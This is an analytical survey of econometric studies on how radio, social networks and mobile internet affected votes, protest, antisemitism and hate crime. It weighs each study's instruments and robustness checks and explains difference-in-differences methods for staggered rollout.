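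Adena and colleagues checked which way their estimate was likely to be biased by predicting each district's signal strength from its characteristics. If the kinds of district that usually had good reception were swinging to the Nazis anyway, districts with stronger predicted signals should have had larger Nazi gains in March 1933. They had slightly smaller gains. The positive effect of signal strength is therefore less likely to come from differences between districts, at least if unmeasured differences worked in the same direction as measured ones.

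The possibility that the Nazis were catching up is harder to dismiss. If hostile broadcasts had held the party back in districts with good reception, its vote there might have recovered once those broadcasts stopped, even if the stations had broadcast nothing afterwards. The gain in 1933 was smaller than the earlier loss (0.4 points compared with 0.6), which is consistent with a recovery. If the gain was a recovery, radio still influenced votes, but the results would not show that Nazi propaganda won many new supporters.

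The study's margins of error for votes are more conservative than those in Rubin's work on the printing press because they are based on differences between large electoral regions rather than small territories.

### Party members and antisemitic acts

Between February and May 1933, after the change of government, a signal 10 decibels stronger was associated with about 5% more new Nazi Party members. However, the membership figures don't show the reversal. Between January 1932 and January 1933, when the broadcasts were still mostly hostile to the Nazis, a stronger signal was associated with about 3% more new members, though this estimate is not statistically significant. Many Germans also joined in the spring of 1933 to protect their careers, so new memberships are a poor measure of persuasion.

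Adena and colleagues compared discrimination and violence against Jews across 1,332 towns and cities. In 1933 and 1934, a signal 10 decibels stronger was associated with about 2.4 more incidents a year per hundred towns. From 1929 to 1932, the estimate was negative but not significant. A combined analysis using the content score finds a significant reversal, but its standard errors are calculated as if each town were independent of its neighbours. The estimate is only about twice its standard error, so a modest correction could make it insignificant.

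They also studied later antisemitism, using signal strength in 1937. Towns with a signal 10 decibels stronger had about 21% more deportations of Jews before 1942 and sent about 21% more letters to *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic newspaper that printed readers' denunciations of Jews and people friendly with them. They detected no relationship between signal strength and attacks on synagogues. The letters are better evidence of ordinary people's attitudes, because officials organized the deportations.

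These comparisons lack the main strength of the voting results because the radio's message did not change again after 1933. A permanent difference between towns could therefore explain these later results. The Nazis had also run the network for four years by 1937 and could have improved reception in places that mattered to them.

### Where hostility was already strong

Adena and colleagues wanted to know whether the broadcasts had different effects in places with a history of antisemitism, so they needed a measure of earlier antisemitism that radio could not have influenced. They used medieval pogroms, a measure from Voigtländer and Voth's *Persecution Perpetuated*. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population between 1348 and 1350, and many people blamed the Jews. Some towns with a Jewish community attacked it and others did not. Voigtländer and Voth found that towns with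 a pogrom during the plague also had more antisemitic violence and more Nazi votes in the 1920s, almost 600 years later.

Adena and colleagues could apply this measure to about 300 towns. The estimated effects of a signal 10 decibels stronger are:

| | Towns with a medieval pogrom | Towns without one |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to *Der Stürmer* | 19% more | 48% fewer |
| Deportations before 1942 | 15% more | 30% fewer |

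The broadcasts seem to have increased antisemitism in towns where it had a long history and caused a backlash in towns where it didn't. The difference between the two groups is highly significant for both letters and deportations. The backlash is clear for letters but significant only at the 10% level for deportations. Again, there is no effect on attacks on synagogues.

If the pattern is real, radio provoked antisemitic acts in some towns and prevented them in others, so its average effect would be misleading. About 72% of the towns in a similar sample had a pogrom, and with that proportion the two effects on deportations would almost exactly cancel out.

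The same proportion implies that the evidence for a backlash comes from fewer than 90 towns. The finding also depends on how earlier antisemitism is measured. Adena and colleagues also used a second measure, the 1924 vote for a far-right party that stood in for the banned Nazis, which was available for over 1,300 towns. Where that party had won a tenth of the vote, a signal 10 decibels stronger was associated with nearly 30% more letters and deportations. Where it had won no votes, the increase was about 7% and not statistically significant. These results support the claim that the broadcasts worked best on people who already agreed with them, but they show no sign of a backlash.

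The pogroms are also a disputed measure of local attitudes. In *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, Guinnane and Hoffman (2025) point out that pogroms depended partly on whether the local authorities were willing to protect the Jews. Towns with a pogrom gave the Nazis 1.4 percentage points more of the vote in 1928 on average, but when they compared medians, which a few extreme towns can't distort, the difference fell to 0.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. Of the 16 most extreme towns, 14 were in Bavaria. Guinnane and Hoffman think lasting regional differences in politics and religion are a more promising explanation than an antisemitic culture handed down for six centuries.

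The two economists who proposed the measure replied to an earlier version of the criticism. They said it concerned a small subset of their results, and that standard ways of dealing with extreme values confirmed their findings. Guinnane and Hoffman say the reply left most of their points unanswered.

This dispute does not directly affect the evidence that radio influenced votes, but it does affect how to read the table. If a medieval pogrom mainly indicates which region a place is in, the broadcasts may have been more effective there because of the local newspapers, churches or party organization. Controlling for the average level of antisemitism in each region would not solve this, because the effect of radio could also differ between regions. Adena and colleagues also found that the broadcasts had a larger effect where landownership had been more unequal in 1895, so hostility to Jews was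 probably not the only local condition that mattered.

### Father Coughlin in the United States

In the United States, the message on an existing radio network also changed, but without government involvement. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, had around 30 million weekly listeners in the mid-1930s. In 1933 he supported President Franklin D. Roosevelt with the slogan "Roosevelt or Ruin". By 1936 his slogan was "Roosevelt and Ruin", and he was backing a rival candidate for president. His transmitters had changed little in between, so he is unlikely to have chosen their locations to harm Roosevelt.

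Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, compared counties that would have had the same signal on flat ground but received Coughlin better or worse because of hills. A signal one standard deviation stronger reduced Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by 2.4 percentage points, about 4% of his average share. The effect was larger in counties with more Catholics. In a placebo test, exposure to stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect. A difference-in-differences analysis of the 1932 and 1936 votes, before and after Coughlin turned against Roosevelt, supported the main result.

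In the Research Highlights Podcast's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang put Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%, meaning he persuaded more than a quarter of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt. Studies of other news media typically find rates of 6 to 20%. Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states.

The evidence that Coughlin increased hostility towards Jews is less direct. He became openly antisemitic in the late 1930s. A signal one standard deviation stronger at that time made a city about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization, in 1940. Wang found no such effect for the earlier years, when Coughlin's broadcasts were less antisemitic, which suggests that the content mattered, not just the reception. But a few committed members can form a branch, so this finding is weak evidence of most listeners' attitudes. In later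 surveys, people in places that had received Coughlin well reported feelings towards Jews that were 1.6% less warm, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

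## Social media, protest and hate crime in Russia, Germany and the United States

Researchers studying radio could compare places that received a station with places where hills blocked the signal. Hills don't limit access to a social network, which anyone with an internet connection can join. People usually join because their friends already have, so places with many users tend to be younger, richer or better connected than others. Any of those differences could also affect how often people protest or attack minorities.

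The influence of friends also gives researchers an instrument. If a few people from a town happen to join a network in its first months, their friends have a reason to follow, and the town may still have more users years later than a similar town without those early members. Economists have used these chance differences in early membership to estimate how the network VKontakte affected protest and hate crime in Russia, and how Twitter affected them in the United States.

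### Durov's fellow students

Pavel Durov launched VKontakte (VK), a social network much like Facebook, in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students to join through a university forum and approved each account himself. Registration opened to the public in November, and by 2011 VK had more daily visitors in Russia than any other social network. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) reasoned that VK spread faster in the first users' home cities because those users told friends and relatives there about it.

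Enikolopov and his colleagues divided the university's students into those born within two years of Durov, those born three to seven years before him, and those born three to seven years after him. They used the number of students from each city in Durov's cohort as the instrument and held the numbers in the older and younger cohorts constant. A simple count of each city's students would be a poor instrument, because cities that send many young people to a leading university are probably better educated and perhaps more interested in politics.

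Suppose two similar cities each sent 15 students to the university. The first sent 4 in the older cohort, 8 in Durov's and 3 in the younger one, and the second sent 6, 2 and 7. The cities had equally strong ties to the university, but the first had four times as many people in a position to join VK at the start. Numbers this small could easily differ by chance. Of the 625 cities in the sample, only 237 had any students in Durov's cohort, and almost none had 40 or more.

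A city with 10% more students in Durov's cohort had about 1.4% more VK users in 2011. The number of students in the older and younger cohorts had no clear relationship with VK use.

### The protests of December 2011

On 4 December 2011, Russia held a parliamentary election in which there was fraud in favour of the ruling party, United Russia. Reports and videos of the fraud spread online, while most traditional media ignored them. The following weekend, people demonstrated in about 13% of the cities in the sample, which excludes Moscow and Saint Petersburg.

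Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that a 10% increase in VK users raised the chance of a protest in a city by 4.5 to 4.8 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. In an average city, that would mean about 50 more protesters for every 1,000 additional users. Without the instrument, the estimated effect on the chance of a protest was about 0.6 percentage points. They suggest this estimate may be lower because the people most likely to join VK were less inclined to protest for other reasons, such as higher incomes, or because VK mattered more in the cities where the instrument affected VK use.

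The larger estimate can't be used to calculate the share of protests attributable to VK. Taken literally, it implies that the average chance of a protest would have been zero if every city had had about a quarter fewer VK users. The relationship was probably not so uniform. In the raw data, protest was unrelated to VK use until roughly a quarter of a city's population had accounts, compared with an average of 15%, and rose with VK use after that.

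The evidence suggests that VK increased support for the government, so it probably did not encourage protest by turning people against it. Cities that had more VK users because of Durov's cohort gave United Russia a larger share of the vote in 2011. The official count could reflect fraud, so Enikolopov and colleagues also used a survey of about 30,000 people from the weeks before the election. Where VK was more widespread, more people said that the president, the prime minister and the government were doing well and improving. Posts on VK before the election mentioned the country's leaders far more often than the opposition, and most of those posts were neutral, many of them jokes.

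The study found no evidence that VK polarized opinion, because the share of people with the worst opinion of the government did not rise detectably. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a rise of about one percentage point for every 10% increase in users, and the survey measured polarization only in attitudes to the government.

Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK helped people who already opposed the government to organize. About two thirds of the cities with protests had VK groups or events for organizing them. VK's effect on protest was greater in larger cities, where it is harder to bring people together without a network, but its effect on votes did not depend on city size. In cities of more than 100,000 people, protests were smaller and rarer where users were more evenly divided between VK and Facebook. News of the fraud was available on both networks, but people can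 organize more easily when they all use the same one. This last comparison does not use an instrument, so the relationship may not be causal.

### An error in the distances

The control variables included each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg. In their 2023 *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova reported that the coordinates of 58 of the 625 cities were wrong. When they corrected the distances and changed nothing else, the first-stage F-statistic fell from 11 to 0.7. An instrument this weak provides almost no evidence about the effect of VK.

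They argue that the problem is technical. The corrected distances to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg have a correlation of 0.98, and including two nearly identical controls can make a model unstable. When they added random noise to one of the distances, the instrument recovered. Their preferred solution is to measure distance by road, because students at the time seldom travelled by air. This raises the F-statistic to 14 and leaves the main results similar:

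| Effect of 10% more VK users | Published in 2020 | Using driving distances |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a protest | +4.7 points (1.8 to 17.7) | +4.3 points (1.6 to 11.6) |
| Number of protesters | +19% (2 to 73) | +18% (1 to 51) |
| Vote for United Russia, 2011 | +2.6 points (0.4 to 14.0) | +1.9 points (0.0 to 6.4) |
| Vote for Vladimir Putin, 2012 | +1.5 points (0.4 to 8.0) | +1.0 points (0.0 to 3.4) |

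The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The 2020 paper reported that VK made people less likely to say before the election that they might join a protest. That estimate was significant only at the 10% level, and with driving distances it is no longer significant at that level.

The technical explanation is not entirely convincing. The estimated effects of the two distances are both several times their standard errors, but they would have been very imprecise if the distances had been too similar to separate. Among cities equally far from Moscow, those closer to Saint Petersburg clearly had more VK users, and the student numbers add little once the model controls for this. Adding noise to a distance makes controlling for it less effective, so the instrument would look stronger even if that distance were an important control.

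With the corrected straight-line distances, Durov's cohort predicts protests about as well as before. If the cohort predicts protests but not VK use, it may have affected protests by some other route, which would violate the exclusion restriction. But the first stage is imprecise, so the cohort may still have had a modest effect on VK use. The case for driving distances is reasonable, but the researchers made it only after the original analysis had failed, and the result deserves less confidence than it did in 2020.

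### Hate crime and earlier nationalism

Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, used the same instrument to study violence against minorities. They expected VK to have the largest effect where many people were already hostile. Because VK could have influenced hostility after its launch, they measured earlier nationalism by each city's vote for Rodina ("Motherland") in December 2003, the last parliamentary election before Durov launched VK. Rodina, an openly nationalist party, won 9.2% nationally.

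The hate crime data come from SOVA, a Russian non-governmental organization, and cover murders, assaults and death threats from 2007 to 2015. A 10% increase in VK users raised hate crime by an estimated 21.7% in the city where Rodina had done best, and by close to zero in the city where it had done worst. The average effect across all cities was not statistically significant, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a large effect.

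These estimates for the most and least nationalist cities depend on the assumption that the effect rises linearly with the Rodina vote. Support for Rodina was also not randomly distributed across cities, so it could be a proxy for something else about a city, such as unemployment or a weak police force. The use of medieval pogroms in the German radio study has the same weakness, though a vote three years before VK's launch measures prior hostility much more directly than a fourteenth-century massacre does.

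The effect was strongest for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests that VK helped attackers find each other. But the pattern also appeared for ethnic hate crimes committed by one person, so coordination is probably not the whole explanation.

As a placebo test, Bursztyn and colleagues looked at hate crimes from 2004 to 2006, almost all of which came before VK. They found no significant positive effect, even in the most nationalist cities, but SOVA's records for those years are incomplete. VK may also have made attacks more visible, so that more of them entered the database. That should have mattered most in small cities with few journalists, and more as VK grew. Instead, the estimated effect was larger in bigger cities and, if anything, declined over time. Recorded hate crime also fell across Russia while VK was growing, so the study is evidence only that some cities had more hate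 crime than they would have had with fewer VK users.

### Measuring hidden hostility

To find out whether VK also changed attitudes, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities in 2018. Because people may not admit to prejudice, the survey used a list experiment. Half of the respondents saw four harmless statements, for example about reading newspapers, and reported only how many they agreed with. The other half did the same with a fifth statement added: "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." The second group agreed with about 0.38 more statements on average, which implies that about 38% of respondents agreed with the fifth, although no one can tell which individuals did. When asked directly, 33% admitted to such feelings.

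According to the study, 10% more VK users raised the hidden share by 9.5 percentage points. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level and is too large to take literally, since it implies that doubling the number of users would make about two thirds of the population newly hostile. The typical city also had only 39 respondents, or about 20 in each half of the experiment.

The original 2019 version and the February 2024 revision agree about hate crime but differ about attitudes. The 2019 version found that VK made young and less educated people more xenophobic but did not make people more open about such views. The 2024 version finds that VK made the population as a whole more xenophobic and less willing to express xenophobia openly. The estimates are still higher for the young (21 points, compared with 4 for older people) and for the less educated, but neither difference is statistically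 significant. The later version also uses the corrected distances. The hate crime result seems more reliable than the attitude result, which changed more between versions and depends on small samples.

### What an outage removes

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied the effect of particular posts in Germany, rather than the arrival of a network. The far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) had a large following on Facebook, where hostility to refugees rose and fell over time. Müller and Schwarz found that when anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook rose, violent crimes against refugees increased more in towns with higher social media use than in otherwise similar towns.

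This is a form of difference-in-differences, and it has a weakness. News of a crime by a refugee could prompt angry posts and also lead to attacks, and towns with many Facebook users might react more strongly to such news even if they had only television. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at what happened when Facebook or the internet stopped working. These made-up figures show how the test works:

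| Attacks per 1,000 towns in a week | Few hostile posts | Many hostile posts | Many hostile posts, during an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with high Facebook use | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Towns with low Facebook use | 3 | 5 | 5 |

In an ordinary week, a wave of hostile posts goes with 6 more attacks in the high-use towns and 2 more in the low-use towns, a difference of 4. During an outage, the increases are 3 and 2, a difference of 1. The outage doesn't change how many refugees live in a town, how hostile its people were beforehand or what is on television. If one of those things had caused the difference of 4, that difference should have lasted through the outage.

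Müller and Schwarz found that the relationship weakened during internet outages and that the effect was stronger where users interacted more. Posts about subjects other than refugees did not predict attacks, and the news cycle did not explain the result. Together, these findings make it hard to attribute the whole pattern to differences between towns.

However, an outage leaves the effects of earlier use in place. If people spent years on Facebook becoming more hostile to refugees, they won't change their minds when it goes down for a day, and those who met there may already have each other's phone numbers. The test therefore measures how far access to the network triggers attacks at that moment. The total effect of Facebook's arrival could be much larger, or it could be smaller, because some attackers may wait until the outage ends. Bursztyn and colleagues similarly object that hostile posts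 may shift hate crimes to particular days without increasing their number.

An internet outage cuts off news sites and messaging along with Facebook, and local reporters may take longer to record an attack. An outage of Facebook alone better isolates the platform's effect, but it usually affects the whole country at once, so there are few cases to study and each coincides with whatever else happened that day. Using outages of AI services to test their effects would have the same drawbacks.

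### Twitter and a festival in Texas

*From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2023) studies the United States by combining a chance event in Twitter's early growth with the timing of a political campaign. In March 2007, when Twitter was less than a year old, it promoted itself at South by Southwest, a festival of music, film and technology in Austin, Texas. The number of daily tweets tripled during the festival. People who joined there kept using Twitter at home, and years later their counties still had more Twitter users than others.

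The instrument is the number of people in a county who follow the festival's Twitter account and joined Twitter in March 2007. Counties with many festival fans may be unusual, so Müller and Schwarz control for the number of followers who joined in earlier months. These earlier joiners serve the same purpose as the neighbouring student cohorts in the Russian study.

The frequency of anti-Muslim hate crimes in FBI records doubled after the 2016 presidential primaries, in which Donald Trump won the Republican nomination. In the 2022 version of the study, the increase was 32% larger in counties where Twitter use was one standard deviation higher. The estimate for crimes against Hispanics, whom Trump also often targeted, was similar but slightly weaker. Before the campaign, hate crimes had followed the same trend in counties where many users joined Twitter at the festival as in other counties.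 During the campaign, hate crimes did not rise in counties where the festival's followers had joined Twitter before it took place.

The estimate depends on which crimes people report and how the police classify them. Many hate crimes never reach the FBI's records, and victims in counties with many Twitter users might have become more willing to report them. Müller and Schwarz found no significant change in reporting in a national survey of crime victims. The survey can't show whether reporting changed only in the counties with many Twitter users, but Müller and Schwarz conclude that at least part of the increase in hate crime was real.

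Twitter had been popular for years before 2016 without producing more hate crime in these counties, so the study estimates the effect of Twitter combined with Trump's campaign. This resembles the German radio results, where the effect changed with the broadcasts. The Twitter effect was also stronger in counties where hate crimes were already frequent, which agrees with the Russian findings.

### The days after Trump's tweets

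Müller and Schwarz also found more anti-Muslim hate crimes in the days after Trump tweeted about Islam. This relationship appeared only after his campaign began, and the increase came mainly from counties with many Twitter users. His followers also posted more anti-Muslim messages after these tweets.

A terrorist attack could prompt both a tweet and a hate crime, so a tweet that comes before a hate crime did not necessarily cause it. Müller and Schwarz controlled for how much attention the public was paying to topics about Muslims, then used Trump's golf days as an instrument. In 2017, he played golf on more than 90 days. On those days he tweeted about as often as usual, but more about Muslims and the media and less about policy. The increase in tweets about Muslims on golf days also predicted more hate crimes.

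But golf is more common at weekends and in good weather, when more people are out in public, so a fair comparison must control for the day of the week and the season. The golf data also cover less than a year.

Even if the instrument is sound, it doesn't isolate Twitter's effect. Cable news channels, especially Fox News, also mentioned Muslims more after Trump's tweets, so some attackers may have been reacting to television. Attacks were concentrated in counties with many Twitter users, which makes this less likely, but Müller and Schwarz acknowledge that such counties may also have more minority residents and therefore more potential victims. The evidence that Trump's messages preceded attacks is stronger than the evidence that people had to see them on Twitter.

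### Are early users a sign of something else?

The Russian and American instruments both depend on early users, whose home towns may have had more students, more money or more interest in politics. These differences could have led to protests or hate crimes without any social network. The local effect also applies only to places where a few early users could win over many others. *From Tweets to the Streets* (Gylfason, 2022), a master's thesis that applies the festival instrument to American protests, describes these as places with many people who are similar to the festival's visitors or who like to try new technology.

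The neighbouring cohorts and the earlier festival followers are meant to remove such differences. They work well for permanent differences, such as a city's long-standing ties to a university, but not for changes that happened at the same time as the accident. For example, a Russian city that became prosperous around 2000 might have sent more students to Saint Petersburg in just those years and had a larger middle class ready to protest in 2011.

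Enikolopov and colleagues tested whether cities that sent away many students of Durov's age were different regardless of where the students went. They repeated their first stage with students from 62 other Russian universities, whose numbers should also have predicted VK use if the cities were different in this way. Only four universities had a stronger relationship than Durov's university, and two of those were also in Saint Petersburg, where students could have heard about VK early. This is good evidence that something about Saint Petersburg in those years mattered for VK's spread.

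The placebo tests on earlier politics are more mixed. Of 39 results from elections before VK, only one was significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. VK use also did not predict protests in the late Soviet period, labour protests around 2000 or protests over social benefits in 2005. But the estimates for the size of those protests are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for 2011.

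Comparing the cohorts directly gives less reassuring results. With the corrected straight-line distances, Durov's cohort predicts whether a city had a protest better than the older cohort does, but its advantage over the younger cohort could be due to chance. Neither difference is statistically clear for the number of protesters. Enikolopov and colleagues point out that younger students attended the university after VK existed and could have spread it themselves. This is plausible, but it makes the younger cohort a less useful control.

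The most relevant placebo test in the American study found no rise in hate crime in counties where festival followers had joined Twitter before the festival. But few people used Twitter then, so the test may have had little chance of detecting a problem. The parallel trends before 2016 rule out a gap that was already growing, but not the possibility that young, well-connected counties responded differently to Trump's campaign for reasons unrelated to Twitter.

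In Gylfason's results, each additional festival follower who had joined around March 2007 was associated with about 5% more Twitter activity in a county and 13 more demonstrations between January 2020 and November 2021. The average county had only 11 demonstrations. It seems unlikely that 5% more tweeting could more than double that number, so the instrument may be picking up large cities or politically active populations that the controls don't fully capture.

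Zhao's objection to distance instruments is weaker here, because the number of students or festival visitors can differ sharply between neighbouring towns. Enikolopov and colleagues report that their main results hold when they allow for similarities between nearby cities. But the trouble with the corrected distances shows that geography can still matter. Experiments that change individuals' feeds avoid these problems, though they can't show what happens when a whole city joins a social network.

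### Late users and Black Lives Matter

People who join a network early may respond differently from those who join when it has millions of users. In *Late Adoption and Collective Action*, Casanueva Artís, Avetian and colleagues (2024) studied Americans who joined Twitter between late January and late May 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On 25 May, a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and a video of the killing set off the largest wave of protests in the history of Black Lives Matter, a movement against racism and police violence. More than half of the counties that held a Black Lives Matter protest that year had never had one before.

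Casanueva Artís and colleagues' instrument combines the 2007 festival with superspreading events, gatherings where many people caught COVID-19 at once. A nearby outbreak gave people a reason to look for news and company online, and they were more likely to choose Twitter if many people in their county already used it. The researchers counted outbreaks outside each county but within 200 kilometres of it, and used only the combined effect of outbreaks and festival users.

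Suppose new Twitter accounts rise by 10% in counties with neither pandemic outbreaks nor festival users, by 14% in those with only outbreaks, by 12% in those with only festival users, and by 22% in those with both. If the two influences added up, the last figure would be 16%, so the combination accounts for the other 6 points. A similar calculation for protests shows whether they were also more common than the sum of the two influences would predict. A county can be unusual because of its festival users or because of the pandemic without biasing the result, but the combination of the two must not affect protest except through Twitter.

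Among counties that had never had a Black Lives Matter protest, a 1% increase in late users raised the chance of a protest in the three weeks after George Floyd's murder by 0.4 percentage points. It also increased these users' tweets about the movement by 0.8%. The instrument was unrelated to earlier protests, distance from Minneapolis and state lockdown policies. A separate analysis found that, in the 16 months before the murder, protests had followed the same trend in counties that gained many late users as in other counties.

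Late users did not clearly increase protests by right-wing groups such as the Proud Boys, or tweets with slogans opposed to Black Lives Matter, but they did increase protests against masks and social distancing. Casanueva Artís and colleagues cite research suggesting that these protests attracted some of the same people as Black Lives Matter. Another possibility is that the pandemic affected counties with many festival users differently, for instance by leaving more people frustrated and with time to protest. In that case the instrument would have affected protest through something other than Twitter. Controlling for deaths and unemployment reduces this concern but doesn't rule it out.

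VK had apparently helped Russians act on opinions they already held. Casanueva Artís and colleagues believe that Twitter changed late users' opinions. They used surveys to compare older and younger people in the same county, assuming that most young people who wanted Twitter already had it. Where the instrument predicted more late users, support for racial equality and police reform rose among older people relative to younger people, but their views on abortion and the environment did not shift similarly. COVID-19 was also much more dangerous for older people, which could have changed their politics directly. However, the instrument did not predict how important they considered the pandemic or how much they used newspapers and television.

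People who joined in 2020 entered a network where Black Lives Matter was already prominent and had far more supporters than opponents. VK's first users had joined an almost empty network five years before the Russian protests, and little of what they later read there was hostile to the government. An estimate from a network's early years may therefore poorly predict its effect once most people have joined.

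## The staggered arrival of mobile internet, and trends in polarization

Third-generation (3G) networks were the first on which people could easily browse the web, watch videos and use social media on a phone. The world had 4 mobile broadband subscriptions for every 100 people in 2007 and 70 in 2018. Regions of the same country often got coverage years apart, so researchers can compare places by when 3G arrived instead of relying on who a social network's first users happened to know.

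### Confidence in government in 116 countries

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined phone operators' coverage maps with the Gallup World Poll, which interviewed 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. The interviewers asked whether people had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether corruption was widespread in the government. From the maps, Guriev and his colleagues calculated what share of each region's population could get a 3G signal each year. Leaving out control variables such as income and unemployment, their model is:

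confidence = region's usual level + world level in that year + γ × share of population with coverage

For confidence in the national government, γ is −0.063, so going from no coverage to full coverage lowers confidence by 6.3 percentage points. Coverage in the average region rose by 39 points over the decade, which implies that confidence fell by about 2.5 points, from an average of 51%. With the margin of error, the fall is between roughly 1 and 4 points. The fall was larger in rural areas, at 3.5 points.

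The study finds a loss of confidence, but it doesn't measure unrest such as protest or violence. It also estimates that the decade's expansion of 3G lowered the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points in 33 European democracies. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties had no detectable gain.

Companies may have built networks faster in regions where confidence was falling anyway. To check, Guriev and colleagues compared regions only with others in the same country and year, which removes the influence of any national recession or scandal. The estimates shrank but remained statistically significant for five of the six measures of approval. The following year's coverage did not predict the current year's confidence.

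The older 2G networks served as a placebo, since they carry calls and text messages but hardly any internet traffic. Where they expanded, approval of the government rose, if anything. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without going online, did not change with 3G coverage.

### Censorship and corruption

The effect depended on what people could read. This table gives the estimated effect of full 3G coverage on confidence in the national government:

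| Internet | Traditional media | Effect of full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored | Freer | −3.2 points |
| Uncensored | More controlled | −14.8 points |
| Censored | More controlled | +0.9 points |

The first figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but an index combining all four questions shows a significant fall. Confidence fell most where the state controlled newspapers and television but left the internet alone. In countries that censored the internet, 3G still brought more households online, so the absence of an effect there is probably due to the content available rather than a lack of access. People in those countries may also be afraid to tell an interviewer that they have lost confidence in the government, which would hide an effect.

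In the eight least corrupt countries, including Denmark, Japan and Switzerland, 3G appears to have raised government approval. Guriev and colleagues also used an index of actual corruption incidents, based on analysts' reports about each country. When the index rose by one standard deviation, the share of people who thought their government was clean fell by 2.9 percentage points in regions with full 3G coverage and by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points in regions with none. Much of the loss of confidence may therefore have required both 3G and actual corruption. The study did not systematically test how much false stories contributed.

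### When early regions serve as the comparison

The model above is a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares regions over time. But when a technology reaches regions at different dates, an ordinary regression also uses regions that already have it as a comparison for regions just getting it. This can badly bias the estimate if the effect grows with time.

Suppose two regions would each have 10 riots a year without the technology. The early region gets it in year 1 and the late region in year 2:

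| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Late region | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The technology adds 2 riots in the early region at first and 6 a year later, and it adds 2 in the late region. From year 0 to year 1, riots rise by 2 in the early region and not at all in the late one, so comparing the two correctly gives an effect of 2. From year 1 to year 2, the late region gets the technology and its riots rise by 2. If the early region serves as the comparison, its increase of 4 is treated as the change the late region would have seen without the technology. The estimated effect is then 2 − 4, or −2, although every true effect is positive.

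In this example, an ordinary regression with region and year effects gives the two comparisons equal weight, so its estimate is zero. If the early region's second-year effect had been 8 instead of 6, the estimate would have been −1. The problem disappears if each region's effect stays constant after the technology arrives, because there is then no further increase in the early region to subtract.

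Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna proposed a repair in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). They group places by the year in which the technology arrived and estimate a separate effect for each group in each later year:

effect on group g in year t = (change in group g since the year before arrival) − (change over the same years in places not yet reached by year t)

They average the effects only afterward. Researchers can also use only places that never get the technology as the comparison group, if any exist. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) uses the method to study software projects that adopted an AI coding tool at different times.

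With the two regions above, the method gives an effect of 2 for the early region in year 1 and no estimate for year 2, because both regions have the technology by then. If a third region stayed at 10 riots until the technology reached it in year 3, the method would give all three effects, 2, 6 and 2, with an average of 3.3. The places reached last serve as the comparison for all the others, and for a phone network they are often poor and remote. The method still assumes that, without the technology, they and the other places would have followed the same trend.

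Several other econometricians found similar solutions at about the same time. According to the survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), an estimator by Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille gives the same result as Callaway and Sant'Anna's for the immediate effect, if both use places not yet reached as the comparison group. A region's 3G coverage can also be partial and change more than once, going from 20% to 50% and later to 90%. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) extends the approach to such cases by accounting for each place's starting level.

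Guriev and colleagues simplified the problem by looking at 452 regions where coverage jumped by more than 50 percentage points in a single year. Their index of approval was about 3.6 points lower after such a jump, and de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's estimator also showed a sharp fall, with no clear change beforehand. Effects that grew over time are therefore unlikely to have produced the result. However, only 219 of these regions had interviews both before and after the jump, and no one else seems to have re-estimated the results.

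The repaired methods still require researchers to make choices. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) includes eight papers that had already published results from Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator. Using those papers' own settings, it reproduced 52 of 54 printed estimates. It then changed settings such as the comparison group and the weight given to each arrival year. The typical estimate hardly moved, but one shifted by 5.5 standard errors, and 3 of 80 changed sign.

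### How unequal could the trends have been?

None of these corrections helps if the technology arrived first where confidence was about to fall for other reasons. Guriev and colleagues found no trend in approval before the jumps in coverage. But they calculated that their test had a 90% chance of detecting a steady decline only if approval was falling by at least 1.9 points a year, about half the estimated effect, so it could have missed a slower decline.

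Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth's method replaces the yes-or-no test with the question that Roth and his colleagues recommend, which is how far the trends could diverge before the data would be compatible with no effect. The researcher first measures how much the gap between the two groups changed from year to year before the technology arrived, then assumes that, without the technology, later changes would have been at most M times as large as the largest earlier one. An M of 0 means the trends would have stayed exactly parallel, while an M of 1 allows them to diverge in any year by as much as they did in the worst earlier year. For each value of M, the method gives the range of effects compatible with the data, and the researcher raises M until that range includes zero.

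The published figures on the jumps in 3G coverage allow a rough version of this calculation. In the three years before a jump, approval never moved by more than about 0.7 points from one year to the next. In the year of the jump, it fell by 3.2 points. Ignoring sampling error, other causes could explain the whole fall only if they produced a change more than four times as large as any in those earlier years. But the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so if other causes lowered approval by about 0.7 points, as much as the largest earlier change, the result would no longer be statistically significant. The full method also allows for uncertainty in the earlier changes, which would probably make the result look even more fragile.

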